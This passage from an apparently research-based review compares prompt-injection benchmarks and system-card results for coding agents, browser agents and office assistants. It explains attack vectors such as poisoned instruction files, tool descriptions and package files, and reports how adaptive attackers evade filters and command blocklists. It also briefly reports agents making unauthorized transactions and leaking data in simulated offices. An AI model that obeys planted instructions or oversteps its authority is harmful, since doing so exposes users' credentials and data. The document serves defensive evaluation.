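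A complete attack on a clean instruction file needs both steps to succeed. If the steps were independent, the attack would work about 49% of the time on Codex (0.767 × 0.633) and 6% on Claude Code (0.433 × 0.133). These are rough estimates, because Li and colleagues used different cases for each step and didn't run the two in sequence.

SeClaw was the safest of the personal assistants. When a file, memory or skill was already poisoned, attacks succeeded in 10.5% of its cases on average, compared with 69.2% for OpenClaw. But SeClaw also completed fewer tasks, 50.2% compared with OpenClaw's 72.9%. Claude Code shows a similar pattern, and users who find an agent too unhelpful may switch to a less secure one. SeClaw appears to come from the same laboratory as the benchmark, though the benchmark also reports its low completion rate.

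### Benchmarks with simulated tools

Two earlier benchmarks from 2024, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, test agents in simpler environments. InjecAgent has 1,054 cases in which the attacker tries either to harm the user directly or to steal private data. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) reports in its literature review that GPT-4 was vulnerable and that more forceful attack text nearly doubled the success rate.

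AgentDojo has four groups of tasks in a simulated world. The model receives a list of functions, such as one for sending an email, and a program imitates what each function would do. The test is cheap to run and easy to repeat, and every model gets the same tools, but it leaves out most of a real harness, including project settings, permission modes and a working command line.

Recent models now resist almost all attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark. Li and colleagues found attack success rates of at most 1% for both GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.5. On DTap, a newer benchmark with 50 simulated environments, the rates were 40.0% for GPT-5.4 and 25.2% for Sonnet 4.5. They were higher still for planting attacks in RedClaw-Bench, at 64.7% and 62.0%.

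The models may have learned to resist AgentDojo's attacks, which have been public for two years, without becoming equally resistant to new ones. A low attack success rate on AgentDojo is therefore weak evidence that a coding agent will resist attacks on a developer's machine.

### System cards

Anthropic and OpenAI now include results from Gray Swan in their system cards, the reports they publish about their tests of new models. Gray Swan is a security company that runs public competitions in writing prompt injections. Its benchmark reuses competition attacks that worked on several models, and covers coding, general tool use and operating a computer through its screen.

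| Model | Protections during the test | Estimated chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | None specific to prompt injection | 1.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Safeguards on | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Public version; safeguards unclear | 9.2% |

The first and last rows come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, and the GPT-6 Astra figure from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The two companies used nearly the same number of attacks, 1,804 and 1,810. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 27.0%, so newer models have improved on this benchmark. All these results date from September or earlier. Fable 5.2 has since succeeded Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

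In Anthropic's results, whether agents were more vulnerable when coding or when operating a computer through its screen depended on the attacker. Gray Swan's fixed attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 within 15 attempts 4.1% of the time in computer use and 0.3% of the time in coding. When Gray Swan used an automated attacker trained on the test scenarios, 9.26% of attempts succeeded in coding and 0.07% in computer use.

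Anthropic tested browser agents by running attacks in 110 environments through its office assistant, Claude Cowork. The attacks succeeded in 2.64% of attempts with the usual protections removed and in none with auto mode on. Anthropic developed the attacks against an older model, so a new attacker might do better. The coding tests didn't include auto mode's action classifier, so they don't measure Claude Code in its default configuration.

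OpenAI's automated attacks failed against GPT-6 Astra 99.79% of the time, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. OpenAI also trains its models against an automated attacker from the same project, so they may do better on this test than on an unfamiliar one. OpenAI has dropped two older injection tests because recent models do too well on them.

#### Mistakes in simulated offices

Agents can also do damage in an office without anyone attacking them. OpenAI placed its models in realistic messaging, email and sales applications and gave them ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar files. By default, the agents receive a policy on when to ask the user for approval.

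The policy reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorized transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. It made little difference to GPT-6 Astra, which made fewer mistakes to begin with and whose rate of data leaks stayed at about 4%. An agent can only ask for approval if it recognizes that a step needs it. These failures are more like the overreach that Yang and colleagues studied in coding agents than like prompt injection.

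### Why the rates can't be pooled

Averaging these studies into one rate for coding agents and another for other agents would mostly reflect how researchers set up their tests. The table gives an example of each setup choice that matters.

| Choice | Lower rate | Higher rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed or adaptive attacker | 0.3% within 15 attempts, Fable 5.1 on coding | 9.26% of single attempts | Anthropic |
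| Mock or real tools | At most 1%, Sonnet 4.5 on AgentDojo | 62.0% in OpenClaw | Li and colleagues |
| Shipped product or bare model | 0%, Fable 5.1 in a browser with auto mode | 2.64% without protections | Anthropic |
| Approvals on or off | 8.0%, GPT-5.6 Sol's harmful mistakes with the approval policy | 18.8% without it | OpenAI |
| One attempt or many | 0.1% in one attempt, Fable 5.1 on all fixed attacks | 1.0% within 15 attempts | Anthropic |
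| What counts as success | 52%, GPT-5.6 Sol followed harmful instructions on a message board | 84% used the board at all | OpenAI |

Some rows involve more than one difference. For example, AgentDojo and RedClaw-Bench use different attacks as well as different tools. Even RedClaw-Bench uses imitation web applications, although its agents use their own browsers and command lines.

Results can depend heavily on how a study defines a successful attack. OpenAI gave agents a browsing task and access to a message board containing instructions to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-6 Astra used the board in 27% of runs but never followed the harmful instructions. This would be a serious weakness if any contact with the board counted as a success, but no weakness would appear if only harm counted. Similarly, the replay of real GitHub attacks described earlier counted the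 actions a model asked to take, not actual harm.

#### A worked example

Gray Swan's adaptive coding test on Fable 5.1 produced very different rates from the same 40 scenarios. The attacker made 200 attempts at each scenario. Anthropic ran the test with and without its probes, which check tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them.

| | Share of attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success |
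|---|---|---|
| Without probes | 9.26% | 31 of 40 (77.5%) |
| With probes | 2.05% | 18 of 40 (45%) |

The reported success rate could accurately be 2% or 78%, depending on the protection and how successes are counted. The 2% figure is closer to the risk from one attempt against a protected agent, while the 78% figure matters if an attacker can keep trying against an agent without probes.

Readers also can't calculate one column from the other. If every attempt had the same independent 2.05% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would be 1 − (1 − 0.0205)²⁰⁰, or about 98%. In fact, only 45% of scenarios had at least one success, because the successes were concentrated in some scenarios.

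A stronger attacker, which Gray Swan trained for longer, succeeded in 56.87% of attempts without probes and 12.80% with them. Without probes, the first attacker succeeded less often against Claude Opus 5 (2.68%) than against Fable 5.1, but the stronger attacker succeeded more often against Opus 5 (90.93%).

Results reported under one model's name can come partly from another model. Anthropic's cybersecurity filter passes some requests for Fable 5.1 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answered 95% of the requests in the first test and about 64% in the second. No attack succeeded on the requests that Fable 5.1 answered, including 2,826 in the second test. This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted every attack, because the filter may have sent the more dangerous requests to Opus 4.8. But the filter, which is meant to prevent one kind of misuse, may have made the product easier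 to hijack than Fable 5.1 alone. Anthropic says it is working on how its filters interact.

Anthropic describes the adaptive tests as deliberately generous to the attacker, since a real attacker wouldn't know the target's setup and might get caught after repeated attempts. This reasoning is fair for a developer's private session but applies less well to public build pipelines, where an attacker can read the workflow file and post one issue after another.

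### What recurs across agent types

Browser agents, office assistants and coding agents all depend on a model to distinguish the user's instructions from other text. *SPIDES* (2026), a study of browser agents, notes that most defenses in use are probabilistic, meaning they make an attack less likely to succeed but don't rule it out. When OpenAI announced a restricted mode for its Atlas browser, it conceded that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully solved", according to *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026).

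Filters that look for planted instructions often fail once an attacker adapts to them. Maloyan and Namiot reproduce a comparison of six such filters, in which no more than 12% of attacks got through in earlier tests, but 78% to 93% got through when attackers adapted. If a vendor of any kind of agent reports only a fixed test, buyers have little idea what a determined attacker could do.

An attacker can also hide instructions in the description of a tool, which the model reads when deciding how to use it. Huang and colleagues studied this risk in seven programs that connect to MCP servers, including Claude Desktop, a general assistant, and several coding tools. They rated the risk as low to medium for both Claude Desktop and Claude Code, medium for Gemini CLI, medium to high for Cursor and high for Cline. The coding tools therefore differed from each other at least as much as they differed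 from the general assistant. The ratings are qualitative and draw on earlier reports, so a product that attracted more research may look worse.

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, which reviews 39 papers, identifies another shared problem. A program checks that something is safe, but that thing changes before the program acts on it. Researchers have described this for browser agents and MCP servers, usually without citing one another. For example, a web page might change after an agent looks at a button but before it clicks, or a tool might change after a user approves it.

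The review also finds that researchers almost never compare sandboxes with permission systems on a shared benchmark. Each defense may work well in its own paper, but developers have little evidence for choosing between them.

### What is particular to coding tools

A personal assistant's instruction file normally belongs to its user, so an attacker must first add text to it. A coding agent may receive its instruction file from a stranger along with the rest of the project. RedClaw-Bench's tests that start with a poisoned file therefore model opening a malicious repository fairly realistically, but for OpenClaw they assume that an earlier attack succeeded. Project settings add a risk that these tests don't measure, because the harness may act on them before the model reads anything.

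Installing packages is also a routine part of programming, and the poisoned setup instructions described earlier exploited this. Maloyan and Namiot add that attackers can hide text for the agent in the files that declare a project's packages. A browser agent booking a flight doesn't need to install anything, so its makers can reasonably treat a request to run a downloaded program as suspicious, but a coding agent's user may have wanted it to do that.

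Restrictions are also harder to write for the command line than for a browser. The review of 39 papers describes a browser defense that controls network requests, because any change to a website has to reach the site as a request. Commands on a developer's machine can do harm in many more ways, and some don't use the network. In another study from the review, researchers tested 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub. Depending on the kind of bypass, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists could fail to stop a command they were meant to block.

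Coding agents have an advantage over browser agents because they can do much of their work with the network off, as in Codex's default sandbox. Their vendors can therefore block network access completely, at least until the user needs to install something. Vendors of browser agents can't do this because their agents are useless without access to websites.

Finally, an attacker who hijacks a coding agent can use the developer's credentials to harm many other people. A hijacked browser agent or office assistant may expose a user's email, files and money. A coding agent may also expose a token for publishing software, which puts everyone who installs the next release at risk. Two agents with the same attack success rate can therefore pose very different risks, and none of the rates in these benchmarks reflects that difference.
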